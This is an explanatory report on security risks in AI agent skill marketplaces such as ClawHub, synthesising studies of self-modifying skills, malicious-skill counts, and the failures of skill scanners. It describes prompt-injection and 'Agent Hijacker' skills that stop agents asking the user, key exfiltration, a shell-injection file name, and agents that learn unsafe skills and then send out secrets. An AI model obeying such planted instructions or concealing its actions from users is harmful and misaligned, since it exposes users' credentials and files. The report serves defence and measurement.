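*L*ₜ is the agent's current collection of skills, *Q*ₜ is the next group of tasks, *T*ₜ is the record of how the agent handled them, and *E* is the method that uses these three to produce an updated collection. At installation, a reviewer can read the first collection and perhaps the method, but cannot know what the next collection will contain because the tasks and records do not exist yet. In the travel-expenses example, a reviewer would have had to foresee that the agent would fail to open a file and that the employee would say thanks.

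Pinning does not solve this problem, because the skill edits the copy the user has already downloaded. Two employees could install the same pinned version of travel-expenses and have different dinner limits a month later. ClawHub's permanent version record would still describe what the author published, and a new scan of the listing would examine the same clean files.

Self-modification also makes tampering harder to detect. If an ordinary skill's files no longer match the published version, something is probably wrong. Users expect a self-modifying skill's files to change, so a line added by an attacker can pass for a lesson the agent recorded itself.

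A reviewer can still check the program that makes the changes, including which files it can write to, whether it keeps backups and whether it asks first. This limits where a bad rule can end up, but the reviewer can't check the rule itself because the model will write it later. Write protection for the standing instruction files would at least have kept the dinner rule inside the expenses skill.

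Testing the skill in advance has a similar limit. ESET says its checker runs skills in an isolated agent to find risks that emerge only during longer interactions. Such a test could show that a skill rewrites itself, but it cannot reproduce months of one person's work.

If each change needs approval, the review happens after the new text is written. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad rule. The employee in the example did not know the dinner limit and would probably have approved the line about €60. Sending the request to the accounts department would have been more useful.

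### How often harmless skills become harmful

No published study seems to have measured how often harmless self-modifying skills gradually become harmful in ordinary use, though a few laboratory experiments come close. Chen and colleagues call for tests that follow agents over time instead of measuring them once.

Mao and colleagues gave agents 25 series of 21 tasks. In each series, groups of three malicious tasks alternated with groups of three related harmless ones, and the last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session. Between tasks, the researchers erased everything except the skills, so any lasting effect had to come through them. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with several learning methods, all using MiniMax-M2.7.

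In one of their examples, a user asks for a small program that sends a project's secret settings to a team server whenever someone works on the code, and tells the agent to save this as the standard set-up. The agent turns it into a skill. Much later, someone asks for the standard set-up for a new project, and the agent again includes the part that sends out the secrets. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the second request safely.

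All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and 15 of the combinations caused harm in the new session. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1 per cent of the new session's tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5 per cent.

The 1.5 per cent figure is the closest estimate of how often learning from harmless tasks goes wrong, but it is uncertain. In a separate test of two combinations, the agents did harm in 16 per cent of the new session's tasks though they had seen no malicious tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure. The researchers also counted harm only when an agent achieved the harmful goal assigned to that series, so an agent that learned a wrong dinner limit would have counted as safe.

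Two other studies used harmless experience but tested the agents on harmful requests. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 100 rounds of refinement raised the rate of unsafe actions by 4.9 percentage points on average. Every final set of skills had a higher rate than the set it started from, although the refinement used no harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to better instructions for completing tasks, which they say also help when the task is harmful.

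*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with stored experience instead of skill files. All seven models tested became more likely to carry out harmful requests after learning from harmless tasks. In one set of web-browsing tests, the rate rose from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o. When the agents kept learning during use, none returned to its original level of safety.

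Longer prompts do not seem to be the cause. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with general instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to their original levels. The experience mostly described how to get things done and rarely when to stop. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

Both studies show that learning can make an agent easier to misuse, but not how often it would harm users who make only ordinary requests. To find out, researchers could give self-improving skills from ClawHub several months of everyday work, run unmodified copies on the same tasks, and count both incorrect rules and stolen passwords.

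## Low-quality skills and ineffective security scanners

People also publish dangerous skills by mistake. An author may copy an insecure step from an old tutorial, or publish a skill written entirely by a language model without checking it. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found explicit signs of AI generation in 14.4 per cent of 138,133 public SKILL.md files. Those skills had more safety problems than the rest, though this does not show that AI caused the problems.

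### Common flaws in honest skills

Many flaws involve passwords and keys. An author may forget to remove their own API key after testing a skill, and anyone who downloads the skill can then use the author's account. The risk to the user is greater if the skill has the agent put the user's own key into a command or show it on screen, because the key may stay in a log. In its February scan, Snyk found secrets in 10.9 per cent of ClawHub skills and insecure handling of credentials in 7.1 per cent. The 10.9 per cent figure overstates carelessness because it includes passwords that attackers put on archives of malware.

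Other authors request more access than their skills need. A skill that tidies code needs to edit only one project's files, but its author may request access to every file on the computer to avoid error messages. The extra access does no damage by itself, but it increases what an attacker can reach through another flaw.

Unverified downloads are also common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes a real skill that installed a programming tool by downloading a script from the tool's own repository and immediately running it with administrator rights. Many respectable projects recommend this method, but nobody reads the script first, so an attacker who took over the repository could run malicious code on the computer of anyone who followed the instructions. Another skill listed the code libraries it needed without version numbers, so each new installation would get the latest release, even if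 it was faulty or malicious.

### How a flaw can give a stranger control

As an example of unsafe input handling, suppose the travel-expenses skill gets a new script that converts receipts to plain text. For each receipt, the script builds a command from the name of a conversion program and the name of the file, then passes it to the shell, the part of the system that runs typed commands. This works for a file called "hotel-lisbon.pdf", but some characters have a special meaning in the shell, including ones that end one command and start another.

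Suppose a stranger emails an employee a taxi receipt whose file name contains one of those characters, followed by a command. The employee saves the file with the other receipts and asks the agent for an expense claim. The shell converts the receipt and then runs the stranger's command with the employee's permissions. That command could open a connection that lets the stranger control the computer, while the agent still produces a correct claim.

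The script's author could have prevented this by passing the file name to the conversion program as separate data, which the shell would not interpret. A malware scan of the skill would find nothing, because the hostile file name arrives later with the receipt.

A skill that reads text from strangers can expose its user to prompt injection even if its code has no errors, as in the earlier example of the exchange-rate page. Snyk found that 17.7 per cent of ClawHub skills fetch such outside content. Most of them need it to do their job, such as summarising web pages, so the figure measures exposure more than poor workmanship.

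### 31,132 skills from December 2025

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025, two months after Anthropic introduced the format. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills, and 7,353 entries whose repositories no longer existed, leaving 31,132 skills. Malicious skills may have been more common in the deleted repositories than in the rest.

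Their detection system, SkillScan, first checked each skill with two programs. One compared the skill with a list of suspicious patterns, such as code that reads saved passwords. The other, LLM Guard, looked for hidden text, prompt injection and similar signs. At least one of the programs flagged 12,847 skills, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, then read each of these in full. SkillScan counted a weakness if the model confirmed it with a confidence of at least 0.6, but the model needed a confidence of at least 0.8 to override the pattern list.

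SkillScan flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1 per cent. The researchers sorted the weaknesses into 14 patterns of four types. Many skills had weaknesses of more than one type.

| Type | Patterns | Share of all skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Overriding the user's instructions; hidden instructions; instructions to send data out; subtle steering of the agent's decisions | 0.7 |
| Data exfiltration (sending data out) | Sending data to a fixed outside address; collecting keys from the agent's environment; searching for sensitive files; sending out the conversation | 13.3 |
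| Privilege escalation (gaining extra access) | Excessive permissions; unjustified administrator rights; reading stored credentials | 11.8 |
| Supply chain | Libraries without fixed versions; downloading and running outside scripts; disguised code | 7.4 |

To validate the system, two security researchers labelled 200 other skills by hand, without seeing SkillScan's verdicts. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill, initially disagreed on 34 of them, and resolved those with a third colleague. They judged 63 of the skills vulnerable. SkillScan caught 52 of the 63 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137, so 86.7 per cent of its flags were right (its precision) and it found 82.5 per cent of the vulnerable skills (its recall). Allowing for such errors and for a language model's inconsistent answers, Liu and colleagues estimated that 23 to 30 per cent of skills are vulnerable.

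The validation was careful, but the human reviewers used the same 14 pattern definitions as SkillScan. The results therefore show that SkillScan recognises these patterns roughly as well as people do, but they do not establish whether an attacker could use them.

### What "vulnerable" means in the study

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerable" for malicious code, careless code, and anything else that could be dangerous, whatever its author intended. A skill that lists a library without a version number counts as vulnerable, even if nobody ever tampers with that library. Nearly half the flagged skills, 12.8 per cent of the total, had only low-severity weaknesses like this one. Another 8.1 per cent of the total had medium-severity patterns, which could be careless or hostile.

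The remaining 5.2 per cent had high-severity patterns, which the paper says strongly suggest malicious intent, but its own examples make this hard to accept. One such pattern is reading stored credentials, which the paper illustrates with real code that loads saved logins for Google services. A skill that works with those services normally has to do this. Another is running downloaded scripts, as in the installation of the programming tool described above. When the researchers reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23.

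According to an appendix, the researchers also ran 25 high-confidence cases in isolated containers. Eighteen behaved as predicted, four gave unclear results, and three were false alarms, all security-testing tools. Running these cases contradicts the paper's ethics section, which says the researchers did not execute potentially malicious skills. A skill could also have "behaved as predicted" just by reading a credential, which a legitimate skill may do too.

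Liu and colleagues advise reading the 26.1 per cent as the share of skills that deserve a closer look. Studies that count only malicious skills find much lower rates. How widely the problem is spread across authors also suggests carelessness. Of the 4,530 authors whose skills the researchers scanned, 2,891 had published at least one flagged skill, and most authors had GitHub accounts more than a year old. Recently updated skills did no better than neglected ones.

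SkillScan flagged 40.6 per cent of skills with scripts and 24.2 per cent of those without, so the rate was about 1.7 times as high for skills with scripts. According to the paper's abstract, these skills are 2.12 times more likely to contain vulnerabilities, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of rates. About 68 skills with scripts were flagged for every 100 that were not, compared with about 32 for every 100 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 2.1.

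Some of that difference may arise because scripts give a scanner more code to match. Avoiding scripts would not remove the problem, since only 3,574 of the skills had any, and about 6,700 of the 8,126 flagged skills contained only instructions.

### Skills that claim to check other skills

Some skills promise to scan a user's other skills for threats. ESET found several during its 2026 scans and describes them as "benign but ineffective". Some use only basic techniques, which ESET compares to those of 1990s antivirus programs. They may catch obvious or familiar threats but do little against new or disguised ones.

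Other scanners only look up files in records of known threats. They compute a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and use an online service such as VirusTotal to check whether it matches a known harmful file. They may check web addresses in the same way. Changing one character in a file changes its hash, so "not detected" can mean that the service has no record of the file.

Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) describes a small test. Snyk wrote a skill that posed as a tool for publishing websites on Vercel but secretly sent the computer's name to an outside server. Skill Defender, a scanner from ClawHub, rated the skill clean. The scanner also rated itself dangerous, with 20 findings, because its own files contain the suspicious phrases it searches for.

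Snyk offers a competing scanner, and one test skill that Snyk made itself is not enough to establish how often Skill Defender fails. But the false alarm does show that Skill Defender matches words regardless of context.

SkillGuard, another scanner that Snyk examined, was malicious and tried to install a hostile program disguised as an update to its definitions. ClawHub has removed it, though Snyk says hundreds of people had already installed it. A ClawHub listing with a similar name, *SkillGuard Security Scanner*, has no scanner in its folder, but includes instructions for the user or agent to run one from elsewhere. Its author may mean well, but someone who reviews the folder cannot review the scanner.

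### When a weak check is worse than none

If a scanner skill reports no match in its list, the agent may tell the user that the scanned skill is safe to install. ESET warns that agents can present such results with great confidence, which makes even a wrong answer look trustworthy.

An ineffective scanner can help or harm users, depending on what they would have done without it. Suppose someone comes across ten malicious skills, and their scanner recognises three. A careless user who would have installed all ten now installs seven. A careful user who normally reads the setup instructions might have spotted six and installed four, but if they trust the scanner and stop reading, they also install seven. ESET and Snyk give no figures for how many people stop checking skills because they trust a scanner.

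An ineffective scanner can also falsely reassure a company. Snyk imagines a security manager who has just allowed the use of agents and might have asked for a proper review, but stops worrying when an engineer says that the team scans every new skill with Skill Defender.

A simple lookup is still useful for deciding which skills need attention first. A company with 500 installed skills could quickly check every file and remove any that match known malware. A match is good evidence of danger, though the absence of one proves little. Antivirus engines already recognised the program that the "Yahoo Finance" skill led to, so looking it up would have given a clear warning. After a lookup, the agent should say what it checked, for example that none of the four files matched a known malicious file, without calling the skill "safe".

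### Skills that can spend money

Some skills are risky because of their purpose, even when they are well made. ESET's example is Credit Claw, which lets an agent buy things through platforms such as Amazon and Shopify. ESET places it in a "gray zone" and warns that a harmful update or component could redirect purchases to an attacker, though it does not report that this has happened. According to Snyk, 8.7 per cent of ClawHub skills had direct access to money in some form.

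The audit in ClawHub's *CreditClaw* listing found no hidden or deceptive behaviour, and all 66 antivirus vendors rated the skill clean. On new accounts, the agent must ask its owner before every purchase. The owner can let it skip this step for purchases below a certain amount or in chosen categories.

Some of these limits are stronger than others. The service's own server declines purchases in categories the owner has blocked, so tricking the agent would not get around the block. The rule about asking first is an instruction to the agent, and it is unclear from the text quoted in the audit whether the server also enforces it. The agent may also reuse its copy of the spending rules for up to 30 minutes, so an owner who tightens them may have to wait that long for the agent to apply the change.

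NVIDIA's scanner found payment functions that the skill's description omits. The agent can create links that charge other people, pay other agents, and use a type of card that the rest of the documentation does not explain. An owner could set sensible shopping limits without knowing about these functions.

ClawHub's *CreditClaw* (2026), an audit dated 10 May, reports that the marketplace's scanner found the skill legitimate-looking but rated it suspicious because it can spend real money automatically. A related skill has the agent decrypt the card details and type them into a shop's checkout page. ClawHub's *CreditClaw Wallet* shows that VirusTotal rated this second skill suspicious, while OpenClaw's scanner rated it benign because a wallet is meant to handle cards. Both verdicts are defensible, but neither helps an owner decide how much to let the agent spend.

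ESET is not entirely consistent about such skills. It blocked a video-evaluation skill as malicious for using the owner's Gemini API key, and explained that its developers could later change the instructions to send themselves the key. By that reasoning, a skill with access to a payment card should also count as malicious. ESET may have had other evidence against the video skill, but it does not mention any.

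### Whether low-quality skills also work worse

Nearly all public skills break some rule of good writing. Zhang and colleagues found at least one defect in 91.8 per cent of the files they examined, but one of the most common was a heading that repeats the skill's name, which poses little danger. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) collected advice from 29 online sources and found that over 99 per cent of 238 popular skills went against at least some of it. Because almost every skill fails at least one check, a pass-or-fail result is little help in choosing between them.

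A faulty description, which is a common defect, makes a skill harder to find by keyword search. When queries were based on the skills' own metadata, the right skill came first 88.5 per cent of the time if its description was sound and 82.6 per cent if it was faulty. Real agents usually let a language model choose the skill, so the effect on them may differ.

Experiments that run the same task with and without a skill are more informative. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 87 tasks this way with 18 combinations of model and agent program. Skills selected by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Very long, exhaustive skills added only 0.7 points, and results got worse on 13 of the tasks. When three of the agents wrote their own skills first, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills, partly because some of what they wrote was wrong.

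In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten tasks for each of 98 public programming skills. Across 3,920 paired runs, the average share of automated checks passed rose from 76.6 per cent without the skills to 76.9 per cent with them. This gain probably overstates the benefit of skills in general, since the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Someone who installs a skill like these takes on its security risks for a benefit that is usually too small to detect.

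Han and colleagues classed four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no significant effect. With 98 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results, so the labels need other evidence. The agents' logs provide some for asyncio-patterns, which lowered the score by 17 points. In those logs, the agents followed the skill's templates instead of the task's explicit instructions, for instance by putting required files in the wrong place.

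In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested skills that a user might find. For each of 23 SkillsBench tasks, they picked the five most relevant skills from ClawHub and another public site, and ran each one three times. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, with the five marketplace skills averaged.

| Agent program and model | No skill | Marketplace skills | Benchmark's own skill |
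|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 36.2 | 40.3 | 49.3 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.0 | 39.1 | 44.9 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4 | 16.5 | 18.8 |

The marketplace skills helped the two stronger set-ups, though less than the benchmark's own skills did. Qwen did worse with the skill ranked most relevant than with no skill, but by only two runs out of 69.

A skill can also recommend a method that is too hard for the agent. An exam-scheduling task could be solved in several ways, but its skills favoured a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek in Codex succeeded in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills, and in one run it switched to a simpler method when the recommended one failed. The same task had one of the largest performance drops in *SkillsBench*.

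A marketplace skill's relevance to the topic was a poor predictor of whether it would work. For one task that involved cleaning laboratory data, the top-ranked skill could convert medical units only if the agent already knew which units the data used, and identifying them was much of the task. Cheng and colleagues reranked the candidate skills by how many of a task's required steps each one covered. This raised the success rate of the top-ranked skill by 4 to 6 percentage points, or three to four more successful runs out of 69.

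## How many skills are malicious, and why the counts differ

Estimates of how many skills are malicious or suspicious range from fewer than one in a thousand to almost half. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's own security checks marked 46.8 per cent of its skills as suspicious in March 2026. Etteib and colleagues searched ClawHub and two other marketplaces and confirmed 82 hidden malicious skills among 134,934, or 0.06 per cent. Both figures can be correct, because the first counts every skill that ClawHub's checks flagged, while the second counts only disguised attacks that two people recognised by reading the skills.

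Most other counts fall in between. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned seven marketplaces with its own detection system and reviewed everything the system flagged. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details of Snyk's February scan of ClawHub. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge a sample of moderately popular skills.

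| Date (2026) | Source | Skills examined | What counted | How confirmed | Count | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two sites | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent | Test runs, then two reviewers | 157 | 0.16 |
| February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 ever on ClawHub | Malware, theft, back doors and similar | Manual review of some flagged skills | 76 | 1.9 |
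| March | ClawHub's checks, in Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub | Marked suspicious | None | – | 46.8 |
| March | skills.sh's checks, same study | skills.sh | Marked suspicious | None | – | 23 |
| March | Skills Directory's checks, same study | Skills Directory | Marked suspicious | None | – | 6 |
| About March | Wang and colleagues | 150,108 on seven sites | Malicious behaviour | Two reviewers, a third for disagreements | 400 | 0.27 |
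| March to May | ESET | Nearly 900,000 | Blocked as malicious, including hacking tools | Not stated | Over 3,000 | 0.3 |
| By June | Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 on three sites | Disguised attacks on the installer | Two reviewers | 82 | 0.06 |
| July to August | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 on two sites | High score for malicious intent | Language model; human review unfinished | 206 | 3.3 |

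### From 98,380 skills to 157

*Do Not Mention This to the User* provides the most thorough confirmation. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, then narrowed them down in three steps.

The researchers first searched the files without running any code. A program looked for suspicious patterns, such as code that collects keys or sends data to an outside address, and GPT-5.2 checked the written instructions for attempts to override the user or steer the agent. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4 per cent of the skills. They treated the other 94,093 as probably harmless and did not test them.

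Next, they ran every candidate in an isolated container stocked with decoy API and SSH keys, which a legitimate skill would have no reason to send anywhere. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, under a 60-second limit, and recorded its network traffic, file changes and requests to the operating system. In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as sending out a decoy key, contacting an undocumented address or unexpectedly using administrator rights.

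Two researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills. They read the code and the logs, and compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious, which left 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers and penetration-testing programs.

The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The paper treats the removals as independent confirmation because the operators could also consult user reports and skill authors' histories. This confirmation is fairly weak, since a marketplace has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have called malicious, even if it hasn't checked the skill itself.

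The true number was probably higher. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found about eight missed attacks (1.9 per cent). At that rate, the whole group would contain roughly 80, which would raise the overall share of malicious skills from 0.16 to 0.24 per cent.

Another 93.2 per cent of the 413 contained "dormant triggers" that had not activated within 60 seconds. The paper does not report how many would have done harm if activated. If all of these skills were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4 per cent. That seems unlikely, because the patterns that made them candidates are also common in legitimate code, but it shows how much the measured rate depends on what a short test can detect.

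Wang and colleagues later tested a published tool based on this study, and it caught nine of 100 known malicious skills. They were comparing it with their own system, and the tool may not reproduce every step of the original work. Even so, the result is another reason to treat 157 as a minimum.

### Two types of attack and one prolific publisher

The 157 skills rarely combined downloading and running outside code with instructions that overrode the user's wishes or the agent's safety rules. Liu and colleagues call the 110 skills that used only outside code "Data Thieves" and the 16 that used only overriding instructions "Agent Hijackers". Eight skills used both techniques, and 23 used neither.

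The Data Thieves typically collected passwords and keys and sent them to a fixed address. The Agent Hijackers tried to control what the agent did and what it told the user. One of them, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, posed as a safety tool and declared that its rules could not be bypassed. Another, Slack Bridge, forbade the agent to call the function that asks the user a question.

These names describe techniques better than motives. For example, one skill secretly copied all the user's emails to an attacker. Its purpose was clearly theft, but it counts as a hijacker because it worked through instructions.

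A single publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1 per cent). Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare, and all contained the same 26 lines of text. They included an assurance that users' credentials were never transmitted, then fetched and ran code from the publisher's server.

Without this publisher, the study would have found 72 malicious skills and a rate of 0.07 per cent. The publisher also influenced the description of a typical Data Thief. Of its 85 skills, 83 both collected keys and ran outside code, compared with 5 of the other 72.

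On ClawHub, too, nearly all of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit belonged to one campaign. Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*, 607 relied on a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first. Guo and colleagues conclude that such collections reflect a few large campaigns more than the full range of possible attacks.

The share of skills counted as malicious can therefore double because one person wrote a template, or halve because a marketplace banned one account. Counting separate attackers would give a steadier measure, but that is hard because one attacker can open many accounts. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills, 19 skills in total, in which apparently unrelated authors used the same servers.

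### Flagged or confirmed

The marketplaces' own percentages depend heavily on which scanners they use. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36.2 per cent of the skills it had scanned and OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.9 per cent. The combined figure of 46.8 per cent presumably includes every skill that either scanner flagged. On skills.sh, Gen flagged 13.8 per cent, Snyk 7.7 per cent and Socket 3.8 per cent.

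Holzbauer and colleagues checked how far scanners agree on 27,111 skills from skills.sh that five tools had all examined: the three scanners the site uses, a Cisco scanner and the researchers' own analysis with GPT-5.3. The table adds up their results.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Number of skills | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 8,402 | 31.0 |
| At least two | 2,370 | 8.7 |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7 |
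| At least four | 201 | 0.7 |
| All five | 33 | 0.1 |

Every row covers the same skills, so the share reported as suspicious can be 31 per cent or 0.1 per cent, depending only on how many scanners must agree. Requiring more agreement does not necessarily make the figure more accurate. Several scanners may wrongly flag the same legitimate security tool, and only one may catch a well-disguised attack.

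ClawHub's scanners disagree just as much. *ClawHub Security Signals* compared three of them on 67,453 skill versions. In each pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4 per cent of the skills that either one flagged.

Human review removes many false alarms. Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 of their 620 flagged skills as malicious. Many of the other 220 were harmless skills with risky habits, such as running an installation script straight from the internet. To judge some of them, a reviewer would have needed to obtain and inspect the program the skill downloaded, so a few of the 220 may have been malicious.

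Without such a review, a flag is weak evidence of intent. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75 per cent, but most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools. The paper calls this figure a lower bound on risky content because it did not examine the scripts. The share of skills that are malicious could be higher or lower.

*Beyond Maliciousness* also used a language model to label 206 skills malicious. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 84 per cent received the same verdict. They also read 140 of the skills rated benign and found no missed threats, which suggests that the model overlooked few malicious skills. They have not yet reported how many of the 206 are actually malicious.

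The researchers' rate rises to 5.4 per cent when they include suspicious skills. They note that this is close to the result in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which found likely malicious intent in roughly one in twenty skills, but they call the match weak evidence. It is even weaker because the earlier figure includes ordinary behaviour, such as loading a saved login.

### How the surrounding project changes a verdict

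A scanner that examines only a skill's folder may miss information elsewhere in the repository that explains what the skill does. Suppose a company that makes an accounting program published the travel-expenses skill, and the skill's script read an access key and sent the totals to the company's server. Judged by its folder alone, the skill would resemble rankaj, the weather skill that sent out its users' keys. The rest of the company's repository might contain the accounting program, its documentation and the address of the same server.

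Holzbauer and colleagues tested how often such context clears a skill. They started with 8,153 skill-repository pairs in which both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had found a serious risk. They left out ClawHub, where skills come without a GitHub repository. They then drew a random sample of 3,000 and could copy the repositories for 2,887.

A language model was then used to compare each skill with the project's README file, which usually explains what a project is for, and up to three other files. The comparison checked whether the skill fitted the project's subject and code, and whether the project itself looked malicious. About 72 per cent of the skills matched their project's subject at least moderately well. Only 15 (0.52 per cent) of the 2,887 combinations remained suspicious.

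This is the share of suspicious skills in a sample that two scanners had already flagged, not among all skills. If the same share held for all 8,153 combinations, about 42 would remain suspicious, out of a collection of 238,180 skills.

The method may also miss malicious skills, because an attacker can copy a legitimate project along with its explanations. Liu and colleagues describe a malicious copy of a presentation skill that shared 98.3 per cent of its text with the original. The attacker had added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files. Copying the full repository would make such a skill look more trustworthy. The model also received no more than 100 lines of each extra file, so it could easily have missed malicious code further down.

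Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. With a sample that small, as many as 15 per cent of the flagged repositories could still have been malicious. The study is good evidence that most alarms are false, but much weaker evidence that only one in 200 is real. It also leaves out the marketplace with the best-documented campaigns.

### Which skills make up the total

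Koi and Snyk both examined ClawHub in the first days of February. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 11.9 per cent of those then on the site, while Snyk found 76, or 1.9 per cent of all the skills the site had ever hosted. Snyk's larger pool of skills explains little of this gap. Its scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4 per cent), but its researchers did not have time to review them all.

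Only eight of the 76 were still available when Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their report on 5 February. The historical count is useful to people who may have installed a skill before it was removed, but the skills still available matter more to someone about to install one.

Snyk's two accounts of this scan also differ on how many skills have passwords or keys left in them. The share is 10.9 per cent of ClawHub skills in one account but 0.7 per cent in the technical report, which lists 10.9 per cent as the share with suspicious downloads. The lower figure fits better with the technical report's count of 34 skills containing passwords or keys.

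ClawHub added more screening after these findings. Unit 42 then looked for malicious skills that were still getting through between February and May, and reported five. The screening therefore had gaps, but their size can't be estimated from this figure because it doesn't cover every malicious skill on the site.

Of the skills people had submitted to VirusTotal by October, 18.5 per cent were malicious. This may be higher than the share in a marketplace, because people may be more likely to submit a skill they already distrust.

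Copies also complicate the totals. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and about a fifth were exact duplicates. Removing them makes sense for counting different skills, though each copy is another place where someone might install a malicious one. Skills made from the same template, such as the 85 brand impersonations, are still counted separately if a few words differ.

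The choice of sample can change which marketplace looks worse. Wang and colleagues confirmed malicious skills in 0.61 per cent of the entries they collected from ClawHub and 0.32 per cent of those from skillsmp.com. But Pandey and colleagues found signs of hostile intent in 3.6 per cent of their ClawHub skills and 6.6 per cent of those from skillsmp.com.

Their ClawHub figure was 6.3 per cent before they enlarged that part of the sample from 862 to 2,362 skills. They also deliberately left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used. They draw no conclusion about which marketplace is more secure, and neither study gives users a good reason to prefer one of the two sites.

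### What counts as malicious

The definition of "malicious" alone can change the rate severalfold. The table gives four totals that Etteib and colleagues could have reported from the same review, depending on whether they counted only hidden attacks or also included openly malicious, dual-use or disputed skills.

| Skills included | Number | Share of 134,934 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden malicious | 82 | 0.06 |
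| All confirmed malicious | 131 | 0.10 |
| Malicious, offensive and dual-use | 211 | 0.16 |
| All of these and the disputed cases | 332 | 0.25 |

The highest figure is four times the lowest, even though the skills and reviewers are the same. All four figures may be too low, because the detector focused on written instructions and was not designed to find malicious code in scripts.

ESET includes hacking tools for attacking company networks in its malicious total. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, tools openly meant for attacks make up about a third of the skills with any sign of hostile intent. A company that wants to keep such tools away from its staff may want them counted, but someone worried about their own passwords being stolen would get a better estimate without them.

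ESET's total also includes the video-evaluation skill that it blocked partly because of what the skill's authors could later do with the user's API key. ESET doesn't say how many of the 3,000 skills it blocked for such reasons.

### ESET's figures from March to May

ESET is the only source in the main table that reports the same kind of count at two points in time. Its count of malicious skills grew fivefold in spring 2026, but the number of skills it scanned grew about fifteenfold.

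| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Unique skills scanned | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious | About 10,000 (17%) | Over 25,000 (2.8%) |
| Malicious | About 600 (1.0%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

The malicious share therefore fell by about two-thirds while the number of malicious skills rose. If the figures are running totals, as ESET's summary suggests, the roughly 840,000 skills added during the period included about 2,400 malicious ones, or 0.29 per cent. A chart caption in the report refers instead to skills scanned per day. If the caption is right, the rates at the start and end of the period still hold, but the calculation for the added skills does not.

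The rate may have fallen because ESET started with riskier marketplaces and added large general catalogues later, and because newly published malicious skills may take time to recognise. The drop therefore does not show that skills became safer. Many of the skills ESET found in May could have been online in March, so the higher total does not mean that attackers became five times as active.

ESET also sets aside skills that appear harmless and labels the files in the rest by what they can do. Of the skills it selected for this analysis, 84 per cent ran commands that the user had not started, 39 per cent checked whether certain files existed, 31 per cent downloaded outside tools, and 31 per cent contained disguised or unreadable content. Six per cent loaded credentials from the computer, and 4 per cent inserted code into scripts.

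These percentages apply to a selected group of skills, not to all 900,000, and ESET does not give the group's size. Most of the tags describe ordinary behaviour. For example, the travel-expenses skill would run a command without being asked each time it totalled a claim. ESET becomes more concerned when several tags occur together and the skill's purpose does not explain them, such as when disguised code also handles credentials.

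Tags from different organisations are hard to compare. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of credential access in 13 per cent of their whole sample, twice ESET's figure for skills it had selected for closer review. The two probably define credential access differently.

### Which rate to use

A skill picked at random from a large public catalogue has a 0.06 to 0.27 per cent chance of being a confirmed attack, according to the best available estimates. These come from the three studies that searched several marketplaces and had people check the results. All three probably missed some attacks, so the real chance is likely higher.

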